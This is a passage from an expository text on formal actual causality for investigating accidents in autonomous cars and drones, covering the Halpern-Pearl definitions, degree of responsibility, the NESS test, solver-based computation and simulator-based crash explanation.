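Two models are compatible if their shared variables have the same possible values and if, for each shared endogenous variable, one model dominates the other. The dominant model can differ from variable to variable. The merged model takes each variable's equation from the model that dominates for that variable, and every conclusion that held in either original model still holds.

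The taxi collision from the first section had the equation $C = D \times A$, where $D$ and $A$ stand for the failures of the driver and the automatic brake. Suppose a brake engineer adds a variable in between, $B = 1 - D \times A$, for whether the taxi brakes in time, and sets $C = 1 - B$. This model meets all three conditions, so it can merge with the original. Suppose a road engineer instead proposes $C = \max(D \times A, O)$, where $O = 1$ means there was enough oil on the road to make the taxi slide into the car ahead even if neither the driver nor the brake failed. The oil affects $C$ along a path that avoids both $D$ and $A$, which breaks the second condition. It also breaks the third, because with $D = A = 0$ the original model gives no collision but the road engineer's gives one if there is oil. The original model cannot dominate the road engineer's either, because it has no variable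 for oil.

Refusing to merge seems too strict if the first modeller never thought about oil. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2020) handles such cases by having each expert also list the possible causes they considered for every variable. If the first modeller's list omits oil, the two experts do not disagree about it, and the merged model can be based on the road engineer's, provided that the engineer's model covers and can explain everything the first modeller considered. If the first modeller considered oil and rejected it, the experts disagree about the facts, and no merging procedure can determine which of them is right.

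This is likely to happen often. Alrajeh and colleagues tried their conditions on published models of crime prevention, prison radicalisation and child abuse, and found that real models often fail the strict version. They offer looser versions and a way to separate the disputed part of a model and merge the rest. They also suggest giving each possible merged model a probability based on how reliable its experts are. These probabilities may help a policymaker choose what to try next, but a court has to decide what happened. A later section returns to disputes between experts.

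### Collapsing a chain into one variable

An automated car has a long chain of components between its cameras and its brakes. A modeller can collapse this chain into one variable for whether the software brakes. If $B = A$ and $C = B$, then writing $C = A$ preserves how $A$ affects $C$, and the smaller model is easier to read and argue about. For the Tempe crash, Kacianka's thesis has both a model of the car's technical architecture and a simpler, more abstract version.

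Merging a chain of causes into one variable is a problem when somebody needs to change or answer for a step in the middle. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software waited one second between recognising the emergency and braking. If a single variable represented the software, an investigator could still work out that better software would have avoided the crash, but could not test whether removing the wait alone would have avoided it. That variable would also combine the decision to include the wait with the classifier's errors, even if different people were responsible for each.

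A model can also be too coarse to be useful. For example, a single arrow from "manufacturer" to "drone" is certainly correct, since a manufacturer influences both a drone's color and its autopilot, but it explains almost nothing. Kacianka points out that there is no formal way to ensure that two variables are at a similar level of detail.

Adding a variable that seems redundant can change what counts as a cause. Caltais and colleagues describe a lock on a Dutch waterway, which an operator should open when fish are waiting. The operator can watch an underwater camera, and members of the public can ring an online doorbell when they see fish. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to notice the fish. Suppose the electricity fails and the public misses the fish, but the operator sees them. Under Halpern and Pearl's original definition of an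 actual cause, the public's failure is a cause of the closed lock if the model has no separate variable for "the alert fails". If the model includes that variable, the public's failure is not a cause, because the variable shows that the alert got through. Under the latest version of the definition, which the next section explains, only the logic of how the failures combine matters, so the discrepancy disappears.

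A modeler can start with a coarse model and add detail later. Halpern requires any such extension to be conservative, meaning that each old variable must take the same value as before in every context and for every setting of the other old variables. This stops a party to a dispute from changing the original model's behavior under the pretext of refining it.

### Extracting models automatically

A computer can convert an existing tree into a model quickly. Ibrahim and colleagues' tool added eight suspects to a 12-item attack tree based on a real company's system and produced a model with 139 variables in less than a millisecond. An artificial tree with 3,057 items took at most 12 seconds. TUM, the Munich group's university, has published an open-source converter for fault trees and attack trees. However, somebody first has to draw the tree, which is a bigger obstacle than conversion speed.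 In their test on a running system, Ibrahim and colleagues also read the logs and set the exogenous variables by hand.

In *Practical causal models for cyber-physical systems*, Ibrahim, Kacianka and colleagues (2019) combined three kinds of document about a drone into one model: an attack tree, a fault tree and a timed failure propagation graph, which shows how a fault spreads and how long it takes. In their example, the drone enters a no-fly zone, and the model includes a spoofed GPS signal, a damaged antenna and pilot error as possible explanations. They call the process semi-automatic. The example illustrates the method but does not test its accuracy.

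Other tools start from the design of the system. *Diagnosis of safety incidents for cyber-physical systems* (2019) describes a method that extracts fault trees from a formal model of a drone system and matches them to the drone's flight logs. The toolchain in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) combines fault trees with models of a system's data flow and deployment and, while the system is running, generates trees that cover both faults and attacks. Engineers still write the fault trees and mark where an attack could enter. For a loss of messages, for example, they specify which software components an attack must make unavailable.

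*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* avoids most of this work by treating the control software as a black box, so nobody has to write equations for the inside of the controller. Its model has one true-or-false variable for each obstacle in the scene, and an explanation is a smallest set of obstacles that is enough to reproduce the failure. Because the model contains only obstacles, it cannot connect a crash to a driver or a manufacturer. *FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out users and makers. It links the machine-learning model of a drone that keeps learning in flight to the drone's other components, so that an investigator can determine whether the learning caused a crash.

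The most ambitious attempt to do without experts used existing text. *Building causal models for finding actual causes of unmanned aerial vehicle failures* describes a program that collected 935,000 sentences from manuals, forums and chats about ArduPilot, an open-source drone controller. About 40,000 contained a causal keyword such as "cause" or "trigger". The program then used grammatical rules to pick out cause-and-effect pairs, such as "GPS fault" and "crash". When tested on sentences labelled by two of the paper's authors, it found 33% of the correct pairs, and 48% of the pairs it extracted were correct. The two labellers agreed with each other only 76% of the time.

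The resulting graphs were used to diagnose eight real flight logs. Some of the diagnoses were sensible, but for one crash, two of the four versions of the graph identified the cause as a navigation error that occurred only after the drone hit the ground. The program also treats "and" as "or", because forum users mix them up, so it cannot represent a backup. If a drone falls only when both of its batteries fail, the graph will show either failure as enough to make it fall.

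The program used language-processing models of at most 560 megabytes, tiny by 2026 standards, so a current language model would very probably extract the pairs better. *Data Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (2025) cites work by Da Silva and others that used large language models to obtain causal information about such systems, though its own method assumes that a suitable causal graph is already available. A better language model would still miss a backup that no forum user had mentioned or a staffing decision that appears in no manual.

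Experts are therefore still needed for the parts of the model that matter most in a dispute. They have to decide which names refer to the same event, whether two failures combine with "and" or "or", and which of the makers' decisions to include. Their graphs can also have gaps. In *Data-Driven Augmentation of Expert Causal Knowledge in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ehrenmüller, Kook and colleagues propose filling these gaps with operating data. Checking a finished graph is also difficult. According to the drone study, the only method researchers have suggested for confirming a causal link is a randomised experiment, and running one for every arrow in a large graph is impractical. Kacianka concedes that the thesis offers no concrete proof that the whole process works, only "well founded intuitions". The human part of the model is the furthest from automation, because crashes are rare even in simulators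 and researchers have few examples of driver failure to build it from.

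## Deciding what actually caused an event

An investigator with a joint model of an accident can use it to ask what caused the harm. The but-for test gave a sensible answer for the taxi collision but failed for Alice and Bob, since either fault alone was enough to make their cars collide. Several definitions of an actual cause try to improve on this test. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), the most influential is by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. The Munich group uses the latest version of their definition.

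### Two rocks and one bottle

Researchers usually introduce the problem with a story about Suzy and Billy, after whom the key thieves in the previous section were named. Each throws a rock at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Almost everyone would agree that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not. But if Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test, just as Billy's does.

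This is a case of preemption, in which one cause brings about the harm before another can take effect. Alice and Bob's collision is a case of overdetermination, in which two causes are each enough to bring about the harm and neither takes effect first. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of two fatal shots that strike at the same moment.

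A model needs enough variables to represent the difference. Let $ST$ and $BT$ be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, and let $BS$ be 1 if the bottle shatters. With only these three variables, the equation would be $BS = ST \lor BT$, which treats the two throwers identically, so no definition could tell them apart. Halpern and Pearl therefore added $SH$ and $BH$, for whether Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the intact bottle:

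$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \land \neg SH, \qquad BS = SH \lor BH.$$

The second equation means that Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's has not already hit. The table shows what happened and then the results of three interventions.

| Scenario | $ST$ | $BT$ | $SH$ | $BH$ | $BS$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, and $BH$ stays at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
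| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row shows why the but-for test fails for Suzy. Removing her throw also changes $BH$ from 0 to 1, so Billy's rock, which never actually hit the bottle, now shatters it. The third row removes her throw but keeps $BH$ at 0, and the bottle survives.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The latest version of the definition is based on that third row. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) lets an investigator change the suspected cause while holding other variables fixed, but only at the values they actually had.

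Write $\varphi$ for the harm and $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$ for the suspected cause, which may consist of several events. Square brackets contain interventions, so $[\vec{X} \leftarrow \vec{x}']\,\neg\varphi$ means that the harm would not occur if the suspected cause had the values $\vec{x}'$ instead. For a given model and context, the suspected cause counts as an actual cause if it meets three requirements:

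- **AC1.** In the actual context, $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$ and $\varphi$ are both true.
- **AC2.** For some different values $\vec{x}'$ of the suspected cause, and some set $\vec{W}$ of other endogenous variables whose actual values are $\vec{w}$, the model gives $[\vec{W} \leftarrow \vec{w},\ \vec{X} \leftarrow \vec{x}']\,\neg\varphi$.
- **AC3.** Every smaller part of $\vec{X}$ fails at least one of the first two requirements.

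AC1 requires that the suspected cause and the harm both happened. AC2 is the but-for test with the option of freezing some variables, $\vec{W}$, at their actual values. If $\vec{W}$ is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test, so anything that passes that test on its own is still a cause. AC3 removes irrelevant extras. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause.

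Suzy's throw satisfies all three conditions. She threw and the bottle shattered (AC1). Setting $ST$ to 0 and freezing $BH$ at 0 gives $SH = 0$ and $BS = 0 \lor 0 = 0$ (AC2). Her throw is a single event, so there is nothing to remove (AC3).

Billy's throw satisfies AC1 but not AC2. When Billy doesn't throw ($BT = 0$), $ST$ and $SH$ are still 1, and freezing them or $BH$ at their actual values doesn't stop the bottle from shattering. The two throws together satisfy AC2, since nothing hits the bottle if neither person throws, but they fail AC3 because Suzy's throw satisfies AC2 by itself.

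The same method works for people further back in the causal chain. Kacianka and colleagues imagine that Suzy is a soldier whose training made her throw the moment she saw a bottle. If the model includes that training as a variable $T$, with $ST = T$, then setting $T$ to 0 while holding $BH$ fixed leaves the bottle intact, so the training is also a cause. A joint model can trace causes back to a manufacturer or an employer in the same way.

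Ibrahim, Klesel and colleagues point out in *Actual Causality Canvas* that preemption in machines need not depend on timing. For example, a command from a drone's remote control can override its autopilot. Suppose the pilot steers the drone into a building just as the autopilot is about to make the same turn. If the model includes the rule that the autopilot's command takes effect only if the pilot gives none, the calculation is the same as for the bottle, and the pilot's command is the cause.

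The definition cannot determine which cause preempted the other. The equations must already contain that information, as $BH = BT \land \neg SH$ does. For the bottle, it might come from a slow-motion video, and for the drone, from its design documents and command log. If two parties disagree about which event came first, they will write different equations and get different causes.

The third row of the table is also odd, because Billy's rock misses even though he throws perfectly and no other rock is in the way. Someone might object that a scenario contradicting the story cannot prove anything about it. The usual defence is that the scenario only isolates Suzy's contribution and does not predict what would have happened without her. That seems reasonable, but an expert witness should be ready to explain it, because it would be false to tell a jury that "without her throw, the bottle would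 have survived".

### Causes, parts of causes and earlier versions

Freezing does not help with Alice and Bob, because if one driver's fault is held at its actual value of 1, the crash still happens when the other's is removed. Neither fault is therefore a cause by itself. Only removing both faults prevents the crash, so the two together are the cause. Halpern calls each fault "part of a cause" and observes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of one under this definition. An investigator should therefore report the parts too, because saying that Alice's texting "was not a cause" would be technically correct but very misleading.

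Halpern and Pearl's original (2001) and updated (2005) definitions treat each fault as a cause in its own right. Both definitions allow an investigator to give other variables values they never had. To test Alice's texting, the investigator imagines that Bob stopped at the light, and the crash then depends on whether Alice was texting.

This freedom would also make Billy's throw a cause, because if Suzy does not throw, whether the bottle shatters depends on Billy. Both versions therefore require that the harm still occur in the imagined scenario when the suspected cause has its actual value, even if the investigator restores other variables on the causal route to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this requirement because the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and $BH$ returns to its actual value of 0.

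A puzzle about a shooting led to the 2005 update. A prisoner dies if $A$ loads $B$'s gun and $B$ shoots, or if $C$ loads and shoots a gun, so $D = (A \land B) \lor C$. In fact, $A$ loads $B$'s gun, $B$ does not shoot, and $C$ shoots the prisoner. Under the original version, $A$'s loading is a cause of death, because the investigator may imagine that $B$ shot and $C$ did not. The updated version also requires the prisoner to die when only some of those imagined changes are made. If $C$ does not shoot and $B$ still does not shoot, the prisoner lives, so $A$'s loading is not a cause. The 2015 version does not allow the investigator to imagine $B$ shooting at all.

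Halpern proved that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both earlier ones. The converse does not hold, so the 2015 version is the strictest of the three.

The definition still has trouble with some cases. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If the poison were held fixed and the antidote removed, the victim would die, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival under all three versions. Yet without the antidote there would have been no poison. One repair is to rank scenarios by how normal they are and disregard any less normal than what happened. Halpern (2014) admits in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that this gives the modeller a lot of flexibility, since a suitable ranking can make any causal claim false.

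### Two firms and a river

Causation is also difficult to decide when amounts matter, which Halpern illustrates with two firms that pollute a river. Firm A releases 100 kilograms of pollutant and firm B releases 60. The fish die if the river receives at least $k$ kilograms, and whether each firm caused their deaths depends on $k$.

| Threshold $k$ | Without A (60 kg) | Without B (100 kg) | Causes under the 2015 version | Causes under the earlier versions |
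|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | Fish live | Fish live | A and B, each separately | A and B, each separately |
| 80 kg | Fish live | Fish die | A only | A, and possibly B |
| 50 kg | Fish die | Fish die | A and B jointly | A and B, each separately |

If the lethal amount is 120 kilograms, the fish would have survived if either firm had released nothing, so both releases pass the but-for test. If it is 50 kilograms, either release alone would have killed the fish, as with Alice and Bob.

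If the lethal threshold is 80 kilograms, B's release is not a cause under the 2015 version, because the investigator can freeze A's release only at 100, which kills the fish with or without B's. B's release is not part of a cause either, since A's release is a cause by itself and AC3 therefore rules out the pair. Under the earlier versions, the answer for B depends on what A could have done. If A could have released 50 kilograms, B's release is a cause, because in that scenario the fish die with it ($50 + 60 = 110$) and live without it. If A could have released only 0 or 100, B's release is not a cause.

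Both results are awkward. Under the earlier versions, B's status depends on whether A's valve could be half open, although nobody half-opened it. Under the 2015 version, B is a cause when the river can tolerate a lot of pollution, drops out when it can tolerate less, and returns as part of a cause when it can tolerate very little. B did exactly the same thing each time. Halpern notes that the law would typically want to treat B as a contributing cause at 80 kilograms, and is unsure what the right answer is. (A later section adds pollution permits to this example.)

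### Degree of responsibility

Cause is an all-or-nothing matter under these definitions, which loses a distinction that people often care about. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, each vote seems to matter less than if the result had been 6 to 5. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility to capture this. It is 0 for anything that is not a cause. For a cause, it is

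$$\frac{1}{k + 1},$$

where $k$ is now the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on that cause alone.

In the 6–5 election, any winning voter could have changed the result by switching sides. No other votes would need to change, so $k = 0$ and each of the six has degree 1. The five losing voters have degree 0. In the 11–0 election, five others would have to switch, making the vote 6–5, before one voter could change the result, so $k = 5$ and each of the 11 voters has degree $1/6$.

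Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults. For example, a car might have three obstacle sensors and brake if at least one of them detects something. If all three detect a pedestrian and the car brakes, two sensors would have to fail before the third became decisive, so each has degree $1/3$ for the braking. A designer who found a degree of 1 would know that the car had no backup. If all three miss the pedestrian, each has degree 1 for the failure to brake, because any one of them could have prevented the crash by working.

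The three degrees for the missed pedestrian add up to 3. In the elections, they add up to 6 for the 6–5 vote and $11/6$ for the 11–0 vote. The degrees need not add up to 1, because each one separately measures how close a single factor came to being decisive. Halpern warns that the number "does not act like probability at all". If three different suppliers had made the sensors, a court could not use the degrees as shares of damages, because the suppliers would together pay three times the loss.

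Dividing every degree of responsibility by the total would make the degrees sum to 1, but they would still be a poor guide to damages because the definition ignores quantities. In the river with a threshold of 120 kilograms, both firms have degree 1, so each would pay half even though A released 100 kilograms and B released 60. In one of Halpern's examples, a voter with one vote has degree $1/2$ alongside a second voter who controls 1,000, provided that the second voter could have split those votes evenly.

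Halpern calls the definition "admittedly naive" and mentions several alternatives. One halves the degree of responsibility with each additional change, another gives variables different weights, and another counts how many changes would make the factor decisive. Experiments offer some evidence that people judge responsibility roughly as Chockler and Halpern propose, although later work suggests that they also consider how many ways a factor could have become decisive.

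The 2015 definition needs a slightly different formula, because a cause may now consist of several events. *From Checking to Inference* (Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) uses $1/(|\vec{W}| + |\vec{X}|)$, where $|\vec{X}|$ is the number of events in the cause and $|\vec{W}|$ is the smallest number of variables that must be frozen. In the 11–0 election, any six voters together form a cause and no variables need to be frozen, so the result is again $1/6$. For Suzy, one event changes and one variable is frozen, which gives $1/2$. Chockler and Halpern's formula does not count freezing $BH$, because its value does not change, so Suzy has degree 1. Experts who quote a degree of responsibility should therefore say which formula they used.

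None of these formulas involves a duty, an intention or a law. In the first section's terms, "degree of responsibility" measures a kind of causal importance and does not establish that anyone was responsible.

### The NESS test in tort law

Lawyers developed their own answer to overdetermination, the NESS test, which Richard Wright built on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. This means it belongs to a set of conditions that all actually held and were together enough for the harm, but would not have been enough without it.

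Alice's texting passes the NESS test because the set containing only her texting is enough for the crash, and removing the texting leaves an empty set, which is not enough. Bob's fault passes for the same reason, so the test counts each driver as a cause, as do the earlier versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition. It also counts each firm as a cause when the river's threshold is 50 kilograms.

Suppose 80 kilograms are enough to cause harm, and A releases 100 kilograms while B releases 60. If A's release counts as a single indivisible event, B's release fails the NESS test, because A's 100 kilograms are enough without it. If A's first 50 kilograms can be counted separately, B's release is a cause, because those 50 kilograms are not enough alone but are enough with B's 60. Halpern discusses a similar case of Wright's, in which two defendants release 15 and 13 units of effluent and 14 are enough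 for injury, and concludes that the results of both the NESS test and the Halpern-Pearl definition depend on which amounts the model allows.

Safety engineers routinely list sufficient sets as the minimal cut sets of a fault tree, which are the smallest combinations of failures that are enough for an accident. Ibrahim and Pretschner stress that a cut set establishes only that the failures were enough, not that the accident would have been avoided without them.

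The main difficulty for the NESS test is defining "sufficient" in cases of preemption. In one example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can act. The poisoning and the drinking seem to form a sufficient set for her death, which would make Claire's act a cause. Wright replies that the poison was a cause only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect. Halpern objects that adding this condition does not make the set any more sufficient, because Pamela dies whether or not it holds. And if the set must include this condition, perhaps it should also include that she was not immune to the poison and that nobody gave her an antidote.

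Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, addresses this problem by treating structural equations as the causal laws Wright had in mind. The equation $BS = SH \lor BH$ contains two laws: a hit by Suzy's rock shatters the bottle, and so does a hit by Billy's. A cause must be linked to the harm by a chain of laws whose conditions were all actually met. Such a chain leads from Suzy's throw through her hit to the shattered bottle. Billy's chain stops at $BH$ because his rock never hit an intact bottle, and Claire's stops because the poison never took effect.

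Beckers then adds a mild counterfactual condition to this version of NESS. Under his definition, Alice's texting is still a cause by itself, whereas under Halpern's 2015 version it is only part of one. Lawyers may well prefer Beckers's wording, since a defendant is normally either a cause of the injury or not. The practical difference is small as long as the investigator reports parts of causes. Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) had already given conditions under which a NESS-style definition agrees with Halpern and Pearl's, and all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had considered meet those conditions.

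### A rival that fails on a counting machine

The philosopher Ned Hall examined a definition called the H-account, which differs more sharply from Halpern's. The investigator may again imagine changes to other variables, but only if every variable on the path from the suspected cause to the harm keeps its actual value. This restriction is appealing because it prevents the investigator from disturbing the process that actually produced the harm. The H-account also gives the right answer for the bottle. If Billy does not throw, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle still shatters, so the path from her throw is undisturbed and the outcome now depends on her throw. But imagining that Suzy does not throw changes whether Billy's rock hits, which is on the path from his throw, so his throw is not a cause.

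Suppose two people vote on a measure that needs only one vote to pass, and both vote in favour. A machine adds up the votes, so $M = V_1 + V_2 = 2$, and the measure passes if $M \geq 1$. To test whether the first vote is a cause, the investigator has to imagine that the second person voted against. That changes $M$, which is on the path from the first vote to the result, from 2 to 1. This change is not allowed under the H-account, so the first vote is not a cause, and by the same argument neither is the second. Under Halpern's 2015 version, the two votes together are the cause and each is part of it.

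Halpern considers the H-account too strict, because the imagined change should only have to leave the outcome unchanged. The case for his version looks strong here, particularly for machines. Redundant control systems often count how many sensors or computers agree, and a definition that makes every vote irrelevant once a counter is added would be of little use to an accident investigator.

Handling this example correctly does not prove that Halpern's definition is right, and Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is right. *Counterfactual Spaces* describes an ongoing cycle of proposed definitions and counterexamples, and reports that some philosophers now accept several notions of actual cause instead of looking for a single one. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) generalises the 2015 version of Halpern's definition to settings without structural equations.

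### How hard the computation is

The bottle example is small enough to check by hand, but in a model with 36 variables there are up to $2^{35}$ (about 34 billion) sets of variables that an investigator might freeze. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so a computer can quickly verify a proposed set $\vec{W}$, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. If a cause is made up of several events, the computer must also establish that no smaller group of them would do, which makes the problem harder. It is harder still under the two earlier versions of the definition, which is one reason the Munich group chose the 2015 version.

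In practice, programs called satisfiability (SAT) solvers often handle NP-complete problems well. They look for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner (2019), in *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving*, turned AC2 into such a formula. It contains the actual context, the opposite of the suspected cause and the absence of the harm. Every remaining variable may either obey its equation or keep its actual value. For Billy's hit, this gives

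$$\bigl(BH \leftrightarrow (BT \land \neg SH)\bigr) \lor \neg BH.$$

The solver can therefore choose which variables to freeze while it searches, without going through the sets one by one. For Suzy's throw, it finds the third row of the earlier table. A second formula tests AC3 by letting each suspected event either happen or not.

On models with more than 30 variables, trying every set of variables often gave no answer within five minutes. The SAT method took about a millisecond on a 36-variable model of the theft of a company's encryption key, and about four seconds on an artificial model with 4,103 variables. Calculating the degree of responsibility requires finding the smallest set of variables to freeze, which can take much longer. In one case, it increased the running time from about 6 to 19 seconds.

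To test AC3, the solver might need to list every solution of the formula. Ibrahim and Pretschner removed this need by asking for the best solution instead, the one that changes the fewest suspected events. They used two kinds of optimisation solver, for maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) and for integer linear programming (ILP). Both can also reduce an overlong list of suspects to a minimal cause. In one test, the solvers cut lists of up to 50 events to causes of 2, 5 or 11.

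Both solvers answered all 224 checking queries on the larger models, each in under 100 seconds, while the older SAT method answered 187. On some queries, the older method took almost two hours and the new solvers took less than five seconds.

Checking requires the investigator to propose a possible cause. Ibrahim and Pretschner also used integer linear programming (ILP) for inference, in which the program finds a cause without being given a candidate. Inference answered 63 of 67 queries on the larger models.

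| Task | Model | Variables | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking, MaxSAT | Key theft | 7,150 | 71 s |
| Checking, ILP | Key theft | 7,150 | 98 s |
| Inference, ILP | Artificial | 8,207 | 63 s |
| Inference, ILP | Key theft | 5,500 | 280 s |
| Inference, ILP | Key theft | 6,600 | 1,400 s |
| Inference, ILP | Key theft | 7,150 | Out of memory |

These are encouraging results for an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Models of real accidents have so far been much smaller. A model of the 2002 mid-air collision near Überlingen in Germany has 95 factors, and the solvers answered every query about it in under a second.

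A more serious limitation of inference for accountability is that it returns only one cause, the one with the highest degree of responsibility. For a query about why the bottle shattered, the program correctly returned that Suzy's rock hit it, but omitted her throw, which has the same degree of responsibility. In a real case, the program might return a failed brake and omit the manager who cancelled its inspection. An investigator would still have to check the people in the model one at a time.

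*Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) presents a program that tries to find the full set of causes. It builds up candidate causes step by step, keeping only the most promising at each stage. It can test them on a simulator, so it does not need the equations. It runs in a reasonable time even on large models, but it is approximate and may miss causes. For each new kind of problem, someone also has to write a rule that estimates how close a candidate is to preventing the harm. Unlike the Munich solvers, the program can handle variables with more than two values and models that involve chance.

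## Causes in systems with motion, continuous values and chance

The causal models described so far mostly use true-or-false variables that each take a value once. The driver either brakes or does not, and a rock either hits the bottle or misses. A moving vehicle does not fit this pattern well because its position and speed vary continuously, its software corrects its course many times a second, and noise in its sensors can lead to different outcomes in the same situation.

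For example, a modeller with only true-or-false variables has to choose a cut-off distance to record that a car passed "too close" to a cyclist. If the cut-off is one metre, a gap of 99 centimetres gets the same value as a gap of 5 centimetres and the opposite value to a gap of 101 centimetres.

The constant correction is harder to represent. Elimelech and colleagues describe a car with three equations:

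$$\dot{\xi} = f(\xi, u, env), \qquad u = g(z), \qquad z = h(\xi, env).$$

Here $\xi$ is the car's state (its position, heading, steering angle and speed) and $\dot{\xi}$ is the rate at which that state changes. The sensor reading $z$ depends on the state and on the surroundings, $env$. The controller turns the reading into a command $u$, which changes the state and therefore the next reading. A structural causal model requires cutting this loop into time steps, which quickly makes the model large. At ten steps per second, a 20-second drive needs 1,000 variables just for the five numbers that describe the state.

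Motion also complicates freezing variables at their actual values, which the Halpern-Pearl definition relies on to handle preemption. An investigator might imagine that a car braked harder, but freeze its position one second later at the actual value. The imagined car would have to slow down and then jump forward to where the real car was.

Some researchers define causes directly for systems that mix separate actions, such as opening a valve, with continuous change, such as a rising temperature. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, give two definitions, prove them equivalent, and show how to check a cause with a modified but-for test. An engineer with a working simulator can save work by leaving the motion to the simulator and modeling only its inputs and outputs.

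### Explaining a crash by its obstacles

Elimelech and colleagues took this shortcut in June 2026. In their simulator, LiteRacer, a neural network steers a car along a track with round obstacles, which the car detects using lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The causal model has one variable for each obstacle, equal to 1 if the obstacle is in its original place and 0 if the investigator removes it. An outcome variable, $O$, is 1 if the car fails in the same way as in the original run. To compute $O$ for a set of obstacles, the computer puts them on the track and runs the simulation. The equation for $O$ therefore contains the whole loop of sensing and steering.

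Researchers had already used models of this shape, with one variable per pixel, to explain how neural networks classify images. Elimelech and colleagues show that applying the method unchanged to a car can give wrong explanations. A classifier receives the whole image at once, but a car that crashes early never detects the obstacles further along, so those obstacles cannot be part of the explanation. The simulation must still include them, because the car may hit one of them when an earlier obstacle is removed.

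The kind of failure also matters. In one of the paper's examples, the car still crashes after an obstacle is removed, but in a different way. If the model recorded only "crash" or "no crash", the remaining obstacles would count as an explanation of the original crash, although they explain a different one. For this car, the researchers therefore count two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle. Requiring exactly the same path would be too strict, because almost any change to the scene alters the path a little.

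The model has no variable for the shape of the track, so an explanation identifies only the obstacles that contributed to the crash on that particular track. A sharp bend will not appear in the explanation, even if it contributed to the crash.

The explanation is a sufficient set, meaning a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash without the others and has no smaller part that would do so. The simplest way to find the smallest one is to try every combination of the obstacles that the car detected, but the number of combinations doubles with each obstacle. A faster method first looks for necessary sets, whose removal prevents the original crash, by removing random combinations of obstacles and running the simulation each time. Each obstacle's degree of responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest necessary set found that contains it. The method then puts obstacles back in order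 of responsibility, highest first, until the crash recurs, and searches among those obstacles for a smaller sufficient set.

Elimelech and colleagues tested both methods on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table shows the median number of simulation runs, including the 200 random samples that the guided search used for its ranking.

| Obstacles on the track | Trying every combination | Guided search |
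|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 |

The guided search was slower than the exhaustive search on small scenes and about three times as fast on large ones. It always found an equally small explanation, typically two or three obstacles. Taking fewer samples could increase the number of runs needed. With only 100 samples, scenes with 15 obstacles took a median of 1,261 runs, because the poorer ranking left more obstacles to search through at the end.

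A sufficient set helps an engineer recreate a crash, but a court will more often want to know what would have prevented it, which requires necessary sets. Elimelech and colleagues used necessary sets only to guide the search and plan to study them as explanations later. Their model contains no people or organisations, so it could show that a dumpster and a parked van together caused a crash, but not who left them there or who trained the network that steered the vehicle into them.

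### How far the scene would have to change

Removing an obstacle altogether is a crude intervention, because a crash may depend on whether the obstacle stood a little further to the left. In October 2026, four of the five researchers extended the method in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*. Each obstacle now has two variables, for its position across and along the track, and an investigator can shift it slightly as well as remove it. The distance-weighted degree of responsibility of an obstacle is

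$$\frac{1}{1 + d},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the real scene and the nearest changed scene that avoids the original crash by moving that obstacle, perhaps along with others. With ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, moving one obstacle by 3 units and another by 4 gives $d = \sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so if no smaller change involving them would do, each has degree $1/6$.

Distance was added because the old measure produces many ties. In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the collision, so all five had degree 1. When distance was included, estimates from 200 random samples separated them.

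| Obstacle | Degree by removal | Distance-weighted degree | In the sufficient set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | No |
| 5 | 1 | 0.38 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 8 | 1 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 | Yes |

A degree of 0.90 corresponds to a change of about 0.11 units, and a degree of 0.36 to about 1.78. The three obstacles with the highest degrees together reproduce the crash, so a search that starts with the highest degrees finds the explanation sooner.

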